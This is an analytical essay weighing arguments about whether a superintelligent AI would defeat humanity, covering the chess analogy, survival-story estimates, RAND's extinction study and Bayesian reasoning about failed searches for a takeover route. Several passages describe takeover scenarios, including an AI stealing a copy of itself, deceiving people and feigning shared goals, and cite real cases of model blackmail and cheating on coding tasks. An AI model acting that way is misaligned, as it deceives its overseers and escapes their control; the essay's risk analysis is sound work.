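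The time horizon of an AI's goals also matters. Grace writes that someone who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of her shouldn't spend her minutes gathering money to invest in better chess. Similarly, an AI that mostly cared about the near future would have little reason to take over the world.

The chance of opposed aims also depends on how many systems people build. If each of ten systems has an independent 20% chance of having aims that oposse ours, the chance that at least one does is 89%. If all ten share a training method that either works for all of them or fails for all of them, the chance stays at 20%. So the 0.2 and 0.9 in the illustration could come from two people who agree on the chance for any single system.

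### Whether the game has to be played out

More than two decades before the book appeared, Whitby (2000) wrote in *A metaphor* that the chess picture of a robot takeover is "simple, and it is wrong". He first objected that it has two sides, "them and us", and ends in one conclusive result. People and machines might instead develop together until it was no longer clear who was playing whom. He imagines a version of the game in which "Yoko decides that white was the best choice after all", apparently a reference to the artist Yoko Ono, who made a chess set with only white pieces. Its players soon lose track of which pieces are theirs.

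He also noted that a game needs players who are motivated to play. Based on his criticisms, he advised against giving machines a need or desire to start the game, letting the result depend on one type of intelligence, and connecting machines to the world without good reason and confidence. The industry has not followed the last piece of advice. Alexander recalls people saying around 2005 that nobody would be stupid enough to let a dangerous AI onto the internet, a claim he now considers laughable.

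Opposed aims don't always lead to all-out conflict. Grace, for example, would like some good romance, and she admits that owning the universe would help. But she doesn't plan to take it over, because that would be extremely difficult and require enormous resources. It would presumably be easier for an AI, and she asks how much easier it would have to be to go from a laughable idea to the obvious best move.

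She also applies the whole argument for AI risk to corporations, which pursue goals, seek power, can do things no individual can, and don't share all our values. They cause real problems, but few people expect them to end humanity. One can reply that corporations are made of people and aren't clever or coherent enough to pose that threat. She thinks the argument about AI then needs to include those differences, because without them it applies to corporations too.

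Transformer's *Book Review* makes a similar complaint about the comparison between humans and other animals. Humans are far more intelligent than monkeys and might satisfy their aims better by eliminating them, yet they keep monkeys around, and the reviewer finds no compelling explanation for this in the book. The example shows that the stronger side doesn't always eliminate the weaker one. This is only moderately comforting, because humans have unintentionally driven many animals to extinction by using the land those animals lived on. Yudkowsky and Soares describe something like this in their story of an AI takeover, which could end with waste heat from the AI's industry boiling the oceans. A "decisive contest" must therefore include cases where humans lose something they can't live without and the other side barely notices them.

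Cappelen and colleagues think an indifferent AI wouldn't solve the problem for long. They imagine highly intelligent systems that leave for outer space without harming anybody. The companies that built them would have nothing to sell, so they would try to build another system that stayed and did what they wanted.

Kraus thinks people may also change course before any contest begins. One of his three unsettled questions is "What will happen before the first superhuman AI system is built?" In the book's story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics. Yet its makers do no real safety testing, and when it starts a plague, nobody suspects an AI. Kraus finds this hard to believe, because the world would already have lived through job losses, deepfake scams and perhaps AI-assisted terrorism. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity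 isn't good at responding to shocks, a claim Kraus says it would take another book to assess.

His other two questions are how hard it is to align an AI, meaning to give it goals that keep it from harming us, and whether a misaligned AI would succeed. On the second he writes that "intelligence is not the same as power". Sable succeeds by stealing a copy of itself from its makers and getting into biological laboratories, so better security in both places would make its task harder. Cheap AI models could read its messages for signs of a plot. By the time a superintelligence existed, there might be billions of other capable AI agents, some of which might side with us. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that we wouldn't know how to keep those agents on our side and that the agents might collude against us. Whether the agents would side with us or collude against us depends on how well people have learned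 to align AI by then.

Grace has a different reason to doubt that a modest gap in intelligence would be decisive. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of that difference comes from what society has accumulated rather than from individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. She therefore doubts that a system somewhat cleverer than one person could build better weapons than a whole society. A large number of such systems working together might, and she expects AI to be good at coordinating.

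### "It would have thought of that"

People who list countermeasures often hear that a superintelligence would, by definition, foresee them. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) use a reply of this kind against the claim that humanity will have several chances to intervene. Eric Schmidt, then a senior executive at Google's parent company, made a version of that claim in 2016 when he asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. (He has since said that AI does pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse.) Swoboda and colleagues use Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence, which covers nearly every cognitive task, including planning and persuasion. They argue that such a system would expect people to try to shut it down, and would keep copies of itself elsewhere or make itself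 so essential to power grids and banks that turning it off would do great damage.

This is a good answer to Schmidt's original question, because someone who grants that a system plans far better than any human can't also assume that it will fail to account for its off switch.

But a definition can't make defeat more likely. Imagine a hundred equally likely futures. In fifty of them, somebody builds a system that reasons and plans much better than people do, and in twenty-five of those fifty, the system could also foresee and overcome everything people tried against it. If "superintelligence" means any of the fifty systems, there is a 50% chance of getting one and a 50% chance that it could beat our countermeasures, which makes 25% overall. If the word means only a system that could beat them, the second probability rises to 100% but the first falls to 25%, so the overall chance is still 25%.

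*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines superintelligence more strictly than Bostrom does, since according to Kraus the book requires it to be "smarter than humanity collectively". The stricter definition makes it easier to argue that a superintelligence would win, but harder to argue that the first dangerous system would be a superintelligence.

Foreseeing a countermeasure is also different from being able to stop it. A chess player can often see that his opponent will turn a pawn into a queen and that he can't prevent it. Bostrom's definition covers only cognitive performance, so a system could meet it without having any particular equipment, money or allies. Swoboda and colleagues describe how it might get them by trading on financial markets, deceiving people and hacking into networks. Whether it would succeed depends on how well markets, people and networks can resist a clever attacker,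 and judging that requires evidence about each.

Some tasks leave little room to do better than humans. Grace calls this room "headroom" and guesses that there is a lot of it in general, especially in competitive tasks, where being better than the opponent helps however good both sides already are. But an AI probably couldn't forecast the weather much further ahead than we can, because the weather is chaotic. The essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out that a superintelligence would be bound by the same laws of reality as we are. If the reactions of eight billion people are more like the weather than like a chess position, even a superintelligence couldn't foresee every countermeasure. It might not need to, if it could respond quickly enough to the ones it missed.

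Swoboda and colleagues rely much less on the definition when they consider whether people could intervene before anybody builds a superintelligence. They find this more promising, but doubt that people would recognize a dangerous system in time or agree to stop. Their evidence is that developers still understand little of how their models work and that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. This evidence bears directly on whether a large gap will arise, which the definition could not settle.

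### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues estimate the risk by starting from stories of how humanity might survive, whereas most people start from stories of how AI might destroy it. A sceptic can always call a story of destruction speculative, but Cappelen and colleagues think survival stories can be just as speculative. Their argument for danger has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think one of these premises is false, and the paper describes two ways each could fail.

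In a technical plateau, the science is too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the alignment story, powerful systems exist but their goals give them no reason to destroy us. In the oversight story, some systems have goals that would lead them to destroy us, but people reliably detect and disable them.

The stories are four layers of protection, and humanity needs only one to hold. The chance of destruction is therefore the chance that the first layer fails, times the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on through all four. Cappelen and colleagues calculate this for several imaginary people. The first four columns give the probability each person assigns to a story coming true if the ones before it have failed.

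| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | about 66% |

This is nearly the same product of probabilities as before, but each step toward disaster is now described as the failure of a protective layer. A large gap arises if both plateaus fail, the system's aims oppose ours if alignment fails, and humanity loses the contest if oversight fails. The new description mostly affects the burden of proof, because a sceptic now has to name the layer she trusts and say why.

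Each layer has its own problem. A ban would need the agreement of rival countries and companies that could all gain by breaking it. Alignment has to overcome competition for scarce resources and the likelihood that a system will resist control. Oversight has to keep working for a few thousand years, the period over which the paper considers survival. A hypothetical risk of 0.1% a year would come to about 1% over a decade and 63% over a thousand years, so the paper's percentages are hard to compare with Alexander's, which concern the next ten years. The paper also counts a permanent loss of human autonomy as destruction, even if nobody dies.

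Cappelen and colleagues conclude that fairly conservative estimates put the risk at 5% or more, and that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out a significant danger. The 5% depends partly on how they drew up their list of survival stories. They treat a stalemate between rival AIs, none of which can destroy us, as a special case of oversight. If the moderate optimist counted it as a fifth story and gave it a 50% chance too, the risk would fall from 6.25% to about 3%. The total risk implied by her seemingly neutral 50% therefore depends on how many stories are listed.

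### What the analogy was for

People who predict defeat can accept that its likelihood is a product of several probabilities and reply that they never expected the chess analogy to establish all of them. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends another of the book's analogies, between AI training and human evolution, in this way. It says that evolution illustrates one specific point about training, then restates the argument without mentioning evolution.

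The same defence applies to the chess analogy. Yudkowsky and Soares use Stockfish on their website to answer people who think that nobody can predict anything about a superintelligence. *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* uses chess to answer Mr. Humman, who denies that anyone could be much better than he is. Neither use is meant to show what an AI would want.

On this view, the rest of the case comes from separate arguments about goals and training, and critics should direct their objections there, as some have. In *More Was Possible*, her review in *Asterisk*, Collier finds the book full of "premises that aren't fully explained". MacAskill regards the risk of an AI takeover as enormously important but doesn't think the book's arguments show that a takeover is overwhelmingly likely.

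The arguments run roughly as follows. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build ever more capable AI, and AI that does AI research could speed them up, so a large gap in ability will probably arise. Developers don't write such a system line by line. They adjust hundreds of billions of numbers until it performs well, and they can't tell from those numbers what drives it has acquired. Training a system to succeed also gives it drives, but these needn't match what its makers intended. Evolution selected humans for having offspring, yet humans came to like ice cream and use contraceptives. A system with strange drives might behave well while it was weak, because its makers rewarded good behaviour, and act on those drives once it had better options. Instrumental convergence would then bring it into conflict with people who wanted the same resources or tried to correct it. Developers who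 noticed bad behaviour would patch the symptoms without understanding the cause, and they couldn't safely test whether the patches would still hold in a system strong enough to take over.

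## The case that whoever predicts defeat should describe a route

Those arguments are about how a hostile superintelligence might come to exist, not how it would win. Some critics think a prediction of defeat is incomplete without a route, meaning a feasible sequence of steps that could lead to the defeat.

Suppose an engineer tells a town that its dam is going to fail. When the council asks how, he answers that water always finds a way. That may be true, but it gives the council nothing to inspect or repair, and he could say the same about a sound dam. If he had said that the foundations were leaking on the east side, the council could have sent an inspector. She could have sealed the leak if she found one, and if she found dry rock, he would have had to reconsider.

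People sometimes make sound predictions without knowing a mechanism. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anybody knew how it worked, because they had seen it work in many patients. The chess amateur who expects to lose also has a record of past games to go on. There is no such record for superintelligence, so somebody who predicts defeat by one without describing a mechanism has to rely on general arguments about intelligence. The critics think those arguments are too loose to support much confidence.

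The demand for a mechanism became prominent in 2023, when many well-known AI researchers signed a 22-word statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Week's *How could AI cause human extinction?* quoted a remark in the *New York Times* that researchers "sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen". Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, made the same complaint at greater length in Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”*. He knew and respected many of the signatories, but wrote that they had offered "no tangible scenario". The organization behind the statement listed eight broad kinds of risk on its website, and he could see how weaponization might lead to extinction, but not the other seven. He also recalled that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had to be asked twice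 for his worst case at a US Senate hearing before he said that the technology could "go quite wrong".

Cristianini thought that people who warned of extinction had the burden of spelling out a path to it, because extinction is a very specific event. He also complained that a general sense of alarm leaves people with nothing they can do, which is too strong. A town council can drain a leaking reservoir without knowing where the leak is, and people who fear superintelligence can ask governments to stop anyone from building one. According to a commentator who signs as S.K., the last chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argue for an international agreement to hold off until somebody has solved alignment. But draining the reservoir would leave the town without its water. If the council can't locate the leak, it can't choose a less drastic repair, and it will reasonably want better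 evidence before it drains the reservoir.

In *AI going rogue?*, a review of the assumptions behind existential AI risk, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) would prefer less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how AI is embedded in society. For example, an inspector could find out which laboratories and power grids already depend on AI.

### Three sceptics look for a route

In May 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, of how an AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, began as sceptics. They tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans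 are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They set a very high bar, since the collapse of civilization didn't count if anybody survived. They then examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate).

The RAND team considered three ways AI might bring about a nuclear war: governments might give it a part in launch decisions, it might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might gain control of the systems without permission. The team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, they could not reach everybody or contaminate all the farmland,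 and the fires would send up less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

Pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought engineered pathogens could probably be almost totally lethal, but that isolated communities would shut themselves off and an AI would have to find another way to kill them. The team couldn't determine whether humanity was likely to end this way, but couldn't rule it out.

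Geoengineering came closest to refuting their hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, even if an AI accelerated it, because people could move toward the poles. But industry can make gases that warm the planet far more powerfully than carbon dioxide and persist for hundreds or thousands of years. A large enough release would leave people nowhere to live. The authors called this "a true extinction threat", but added that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

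In all three cases, they concluded, an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they helped it and didn't notice what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without humans to maintain it

An AI that lacked any one of these four capabilities would fail. Vermeer says that each scenario would be immensely challenging to carry out and that none could happen by accident. But he finds it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, and he doesn't think it absurd to say that AI could one day kill us all.

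He rejects a shutdown of AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends cutting the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, watching more closely for pandemics and funding research on AI safety. These recommendations are a good argument for asking about routes, because most of them follow from a mechanism the team had named, and they would be worth following even if no AI ever turned against anybody.

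Three sceptics looked for ways in which everyone could die, and found one that they believed was physically possible and another that they couldn't exclude. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the study as having found nothing, but they didn't find a complete route. Knowing that a gas could make the Earth uninhabitable doesn't explain how a machine could get it made in enormous quantities without inspectors, workers or governments stopping it. The word "conclusively" also made their hypothesis harder to refute, since it is difficult to see how anybody could show in advance that such a plan would certainly work.

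### Extinction is a higher bar than defeat

People who work on existential risk published a reply to the RAND study a month later. They made the chess argument, accusing the team of trying to predict what something vastly smarter than themselves would do.

That objection holds for only some of the findings. The nuclear finding depends mainly on the number of warheads, the area of the world's farmland and where people live. A cleverer attacker is limited by the same warheads, just as a grandmaster with a lone king can't checkmate anybody, so the team could set a limit on what those warheads could do without guessing the attacker's plan. But their judgement that it would be very hard to deceive enough people, or to hide a huge industrial project, depends on how well the AI performs against human defenders. The club player who gave the champion a 50.5% chance of winning was making the same kind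 of judgement.

The reply also objected that the authors gave no reason why an advanced AI should keep to three methods. This is correct, and it limits what the study can establish. Three failures cannot prove that nobody can describe a scenario, though a single good example would refute that claim. Methods that fall short separately might also succeed together. The authors acknowledged this when they wrote that a capable adversary might combine several methods, and that the survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next.

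The most damaging objection to the bar itself is that an AI could take control of the world from humans without killing more than a small fraction of them. Once in control, it could do whatever it liked with the rest, over any length of time. The critics cited the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, after which the Netherlands surrendered. The bombing killed about 1,150 people in a country of nine million, or roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants.

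The example understates how much force a takeover needs. The German army was already deep inside the Netherlands when the bombs fell, and the Dutch surrendered to the army as well as to the bombers. Britain did not surrender despite months of much deadlier bombing of London. But two of RAND's four requirements, the aim of causing extinction and the ability to run without human maintainers, matter much less if the AI's aim is control. An AI that controlled a country could leave its people running the power stations for as long as it needed them. It would still have to gain control of physical systems and persuade or deceive many people, so a sceptic could reasonably ask for a route to both.

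Defenders of the study answered that the critics had changed the standard, because RAND had chosen to study extinction and had never claimed that anything short of it would be tolerable. That defense is fair, but it would be a mistake to read a study of extinction as evidence that humanity would keep control. RAND researchers have studied loss of control separately. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-wrote, reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US officials advising the president. In the second turn, set about a week after the first, they learned that a cyberattack had come from uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. Nobody knew the agents' motives, but the players still had to recommend a response.

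The requirement of an extinction objective is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky and Soares's story, in which waste heat from the AI's industry boils the oceans and people would die as a side effect. RAND's finding that nobody could cause extinction by accident covers only the three methods the team examined, which don't include waste heat. Deaths from waste heat would be accidental only in the sense that killing people wasn't the purpose.

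### Too much detail or too little

If a person who predicts defeat answers the demand for a route with a detailed story, each detail makes the story easier to picture but less probable, because that detail also has to come true. If she says only that a superintelligence would think of something, she sounds as if she is appealing to magic.

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story over three chapters in "One Extinction Scenario", Part 2 of their book. According to SuperSummary's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the story begins in the near future, when a company called Galvanic finishes training an AI called Sable. Kraus doubted parts of the plot, and others objected to how much fiction the book contained.

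A 40-minute video by AI in Context, which retells the story and covers the book's main arguments, shows how little some of the details matter. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains what the makers changed. They simplified or dropped several plot points to save time, such as the large set of mathematical problems Sable works on and the pandemic's several waves. They also wanted an AI more like existing ones, whereas the book's Sable reasons in raw numerical vectors instead of words. Dropping a detail can only make a story more probable, since a pandemic is more likely than a pandemic in several waves. Yet many readers would find the longer version more convincing, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

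The low probability of any one story is only weak evidence about the danger as a whole. The engineer might tell the council that on the second Tuesday in March, after eleven days of rain, a gate will jam while its operator is at his daughter's wedding. This will almost certainly not happen, but the dam may still be in terrible condition. S.K. similarly describes the Sable story as an exploration of how a superintelligence might win. He says the reader could choose another strategy, such as the one in the forecast *AI 2027*, where an AI pretends to share its makers' goals until it is ready for a confrontation.

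The problem with this answer is that an author who can replace any criticized detail never has to give up the conclusion. Whether the replacement is legitimate depends on which detail the critic has refuted. Suppose there are fifty different stories of defeat, each with a 1% chance of coming true, and no two can both happen. Together they make defeat 50% likely. If a critic shows that one story is impossible, the total falls only to 49%. But if forty of the stories require an AI to hide from its developers for a year, and the critic shows that it couldn't, the total falls to 10%.

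So the fairest demand is for the steps that most routes share, with a few examples of how an AI might manage each one. RAND's list of four capabilities is a good model because it is specific enough to dispute and doesn't depend on incidental details. It also avoids a practical objection to publishing a full route, since anyone who knew a feasible way to kill everyone ought to keep the details secret.

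By this test, Kraus's complaint that nobody suspects an AI of starting the plague is a stronger objection than a complaint about the mathematics would be. Any AI that people could still switch off has to keep them from noticing what it is doing, or from acting once they notice. A reader who thinks real developers would test more carefully than Sable's makers do has reason to doubt many other stories too. Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that developers would generally fail to notice or to act, and they try to do so in the rest of the book.

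### The charge that nothing could refute it

In November 2025 three founders of the AI company Mechanize went further in demanding something checkable. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) begin *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by saying that their critics tell them their work will destroy the world. The three founders have a commercial interest in the book being wrong, which is a reason to read them carefully but doesn't refute their argument.

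Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables instead of evidence. They ask for a theory of how training shapes an AI's motives that makes predictions about existing systems, not for a demonstration of a hostile superintelligence. They say that a theory with predictions only about future superintelligences is "functionally unfalsifiable". Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike anything in its training, and Barnett and colleagues wrote that we rarely if ever catch a system plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI's friendly talk is little evidence about its drives, because its makers trained it to talk that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone, which is possible but implausible without specific evidence.

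The cookie example is good, but it doesn't quite prove their point. Poisoned cookies look the same as cookies baked out of generosity, so we learn almost nothing by looking at them. We eat a coworker's cookies because we know how a very large number of other coworkers have behaved. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about superintelligences. The comparison therefore supports relaxing about systems similar to the ones we already know, but the dispute is about how similar a superintelligence would be to them.

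The book's online material does cite six cases from real systems, including an AI that resorted to blackmail, one that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares think these look like the work of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all too human. S.K., who published a point-by-point reply, counters that almost no ordinary person would turn into MechaHitler after reading an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and that humans struggle to explain why some models became obsessed with spirals. If both sides can claim the same cases, "alien" and "human" are too vague to test a theory with. The dispute may not matter much anyway. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay pointed out that a single human who became superintelligent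 might be a disaster too, simply by having selfish preferences.

Other readers there defended arguments that don't rest on experiments. One called it silly to answer a logical argument about a future system by pointing out the lack of empirical evidence so far, because the dangerous behaviour might not appear until systems are very capable. He added that when researchers do produce it early, people dismiss the result as artificial. S.K. wrote that the behaviour might not appear in existing models because none of them could live independently of humans or take over, so an attempt would gain them nothing.

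This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't let a person treat each scandal as support for her theory and each quiet year as irrelevant. Suppose she gives the theory of dangerous drives a 50% chance of being true, and thinks serious misbehaviour in the coming year is 80% likely if it's true and 50% likely if it's false. Her confidence in the theory should then rise to about 62% if the misbehaviour occurs and fall to about 29% if it doesn't. She can avoid the fall by saying that the theory predicts nothing about the coming year, but then the six cases can't support it either.

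A correct prediction counts only against people who expected something else. Somebody who said long ago that AI would become powerful and pursue goals has done better than the people who doubted it. But her success doesn't count against Barnett and colleagues, who themselves expect AIs strong enough to resist human control in some circumstances. Another commenter on the forum made a related point about credit for foreseeing AI that games its instructions. Researchers described this in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but forgot to penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles. Everybody in the field could have predicted more of this behaviour, so having predicted it doesn't favour one side's theory over the other's.

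One defender of the book's conclusion conceded that its arguments weren't particularly strong and asked critics to answer the best version of the case. Another reader thought this unfair to the critics, because a strengthened argument that drops the alien preferences is no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. The defender is right that refuting the book doesn't refute everyone who worries about AI, but critics can't be expected to refute a version that nobody has written down.

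### What would count against the defeat claim

A claim that nobody can test in advance can still be true, but holding it with great confidence is a problem because nothing has had a chance to prove it wrong. It is therefore worth asking what people could observe before any catastrophe that would make the prediction of defeat less likely to be true.

The two sides do disagree about something observable when it comes to an AI's aims. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become safer the way most technologies have, because developers release a system, notice what is wrong and fix it in the next version. They say this is how OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such fixes would still hold in a system strong enough to take over. S.K. adds *AI 2027*, in which a company improves its models step by step and overlooks the one that goes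 wrong. *AI 2027* is also a story, so it shows only that gradual progress needn't be safe.

Developers could check part of this without waiting for a superintelligence. They could see whether fixes for one model's faults still held in a much more capable model, including when it had no sign that anybody was watching. Fixes that held across several large jumps in ability would make Barnett and colleagues more credible, while fixes that broke at each jump would favour Yudkowsky and Soares. The test has a serious weakness, because a capable model may behave well only because it recognizes the test. Good results would be stronger evidence if researchers could also read the model's reasons from its internal workings, and had shown that they could find bad motives that someone else had deliberately planted.

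The defeat claim concerns both what a superintelligence would aim for and whether it would win. Its supporters expect success to become more reliable as intelligence grows, and researchers could look for that trend in contests where the gap in ability is smaller. They could set AI systems of increasing ability against prepared human defenders, on closed networks or in simulated attempts to mislead an organization, and record how often each system succeeded. A steady rise in success with ability would give the defeat claim a kind of support it now lacks, but it would count against the claim if success levelled off while ability kept rising because well-prepared defenders left little to exploit.

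A supporter might answer that the levelling off wouldn't apply to a true superintelligence, because it would be so far beyond the tested systems. She may be right, since a clever enough attacker might find something all the others had missed. But she would then be conceding that results against weaker opponents don't carry over to much stronger ones, so she could no longer use Stockfish or Deep Blue to show that they do.

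Searches for a route could also count as evidence, though how much depends on how likely the searchers would be to find a route if one existed. S.K. would say that people don't need to settle any of this before they act. He argues that if a superintelligence had a 20% chance of committing genocide and an 80% chance of creating a utopia, it would be wrong to build it until somebody had reduced the risk of genocide to almost nothing. This argument is about how much risk to accept, so a person can agree with it and still think that humanity would probably survive.

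## When failing to find a route is evidence of safety

If we search for a route and find none, how much that should reassure us depends on how likely we were to find one if it existed. A woman who has lost her keys can rule out a bare kitchen table at a glance, because she would have seen them there. She would be foolish to rule out the garden the same way when the grass is knee-high, because the grass would hide them.

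People who use the chess analogy treat every search for a route as likely to miss one, while some of their critics talk as if someone had already done a search that would have found any route. They disagree about the probability that a search would find a route if one existed. With a little arithmetic, we can work out how much a failed search should reassure us under each view.

### What an empty search is worth

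Let d stand for the detection probability, the chance that a search by humans would find a route if one existed. Assume for the moment that searchers never report a route that wouldn't work. If no route exists, they will certainly come back with nothing. If one does exist, they will come back with nothing only when they miss it, which has a probability of 1 − d. Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence should change a probability, tells us to multiply the odds that a route exists by the second of these chances divided by the first:

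odds after the search = odds before the search × (1 − d)

Someone who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1. If a search with a d of 0.5 finds nothing, her odds fall to 0.5 to 1, which is a probability of 0.5/1.5, or 33%. The same calculation for other searches and other starting points:

| Detection probability | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
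| 0.1 | 9% | 47% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 9% | 47% |

The no-evidence claim is exactly true only when d is zero, and nearly true when d is small, so it depends on an estimate of how good the searchers are. When a novice looks for a champion's winning plan, d is so close to zero that the claim can seem like a matter of logic. For AI, someone has to estimate how good the searchers are.

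The conclusion also depends on how likely a route seemed before the search. A person who was 99% sure that a route exists would still be 98% sure after a search with a d of 0.5 found nothing. The search would need a d of about 0.99 to bring her down to 50%. So two people can agree about how good a search was and still disagree widely about whether a route exists.

People who predict defeat sometimes say that a superintelligence would have countless ways to win. This makes their position harder to defend, because the more routes there are, the easier it should be to find one. If a search has only a 5% chance of spotting any particular route, but there are twenty routes and the chances are independent, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one. People who predict defeat can reply that all the routes are hidden for the same reason, perhaps because they all rely on science that nobody knows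 yet.

A shared blind spot also limits what repeated searches can achieve. Five independent searches with a d of 0.1 each would together lower someone's probability that a route exists from 50% to 37%. But searchers tend to have read the same books. Suppose there is a 50% chance that, if any routes exist, they all depend on undiscovered science. Then no number of searches can raise the combined d above 0.5, and someone who started at 50% can't get below 33% by searching this way.

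Searchers can't try a route out, so they may accept one that wouldn't work. If they do this with probability f when no route exists, an empty search multiplies the odds by (1 − d)/(1 − f) instead of 1 − d. With d at 0.5 and f at 0.3, the person who started at 50% drops to 42% instead of 33%. If f is as high as d, she learns nothing from the search.

The need to keep a real route secret also lowers d for a member of the public, because her d is the chance that searchers would both find a route and tell her about it. If they would find a route half the time and announce 40% of what they found, her d is 0.2.

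### "I see none" and "there is none"

In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), the philosopher of science Elliott Sober examined the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Taken literally, the slogan conflicts with probability theory. If finding something would support a hypothesis, then looking for it and not finding it must count against that hypothesis, though it may count very little.

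Sober's main example is the fossil record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that biologists have a 10% chance of finding a fossil intermediate between two species if the species share an ancestor, and a 0.1% chance if they don't. Finding the fossil multiplies the odds of a shared ancestor by 100, but not finding it divides them by only 1.11. Similarly, describing one route that would work would settle the matter, while many failed attempts to find one might barely change the odds.

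Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, argues that missing evidence can be useful apart from its effect on the probability of a hypothesis. Scientists who study the distant past often appeal to missing evidence even when they had little expectation of finding any. Brewer thinks this is reasonable because the gap helps them investigate related hypotheses. Failed attempts to describe a route could be useful in the same way, even if they hardly change the odds that one exists. If every attempt breaks down at getting a large quantity of some chemical made unnoticed, people know to check how closely anyone watches chemical plants.

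Philosophers of religion have argued about the same inference for more than forty years. William Rowe described a fawn that is horribly burned in a distant forest fire and suffers for days before it dies. He argued that however hard we try, we can't see any good that would justify God in allowing this. So it appears that no such good exists, and therefore there probably isn't one.

Wykstra (1984), in *The humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering*, objected to the step from "we see none" to "it appears that there is none". He argued that people may take it only if they can reasonably believe that things would probably look different to them if the conclusion were false. He called this the Condition of Reasonable Epistemic Access, or CORNEA.

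Wykstra and Perrine, in *Foundations of Skeptical Theism*, give the example of a doctor who drops a hypodermic needle on the floor, examines it carefully and says he can see no viruses on it. He wouldn't see viruses even if they were there, so his failure to see them is no evidence that the needle is clean, and his patient should ask for another. The paper is concerned with our failure to see God's reasons for allowing evil. The no-evidence claim applies the same reasoning to our failure to see an AI's methods.

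Wykstra and Perrine apply the condition only to strong evidence, which could move a person from suspended judgement (around 50% confidence) to settled belief (about 99%). Weaker evidence can change a probability a good deal without settling the question. For example, if a player glimpses that the next card is red, the chance that it is the jack of hearts doubles from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, but it is still very unlikely.

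By the formula above, a search that finds nothing could take someone from 50% down to 1% only if d were about 0.99. A search with a d of 0.5 provides some evidence, but far less than that. The claim that failing to foresee a method is no evidence of safety is therefore true only of a hopeless search, unless it means that the evidence is not enough to settle the matter, which is true of nearly any search that people could carry out.

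Justin McBrayer objected that Wykstra's condition would disqualify a great deal of ordinary evidence. For example, a man posts a birthday card to his sister and a month later believes that it has arrived. His belief seems well founded, even though he would believe the same thing if the card had been lost.

Wykstra and Perrine answer McBrayer by reading the condition as a conditional probability, whereas he had asked what would happen in the nearest possible world. On their reading the birthday card is not a problem. Most cards that never arrive were never posted, so the fact that he posted this one distinguishes it from the typical card that fails to arrive. Their reading also turns Wykstra's condition into a requirement about d.

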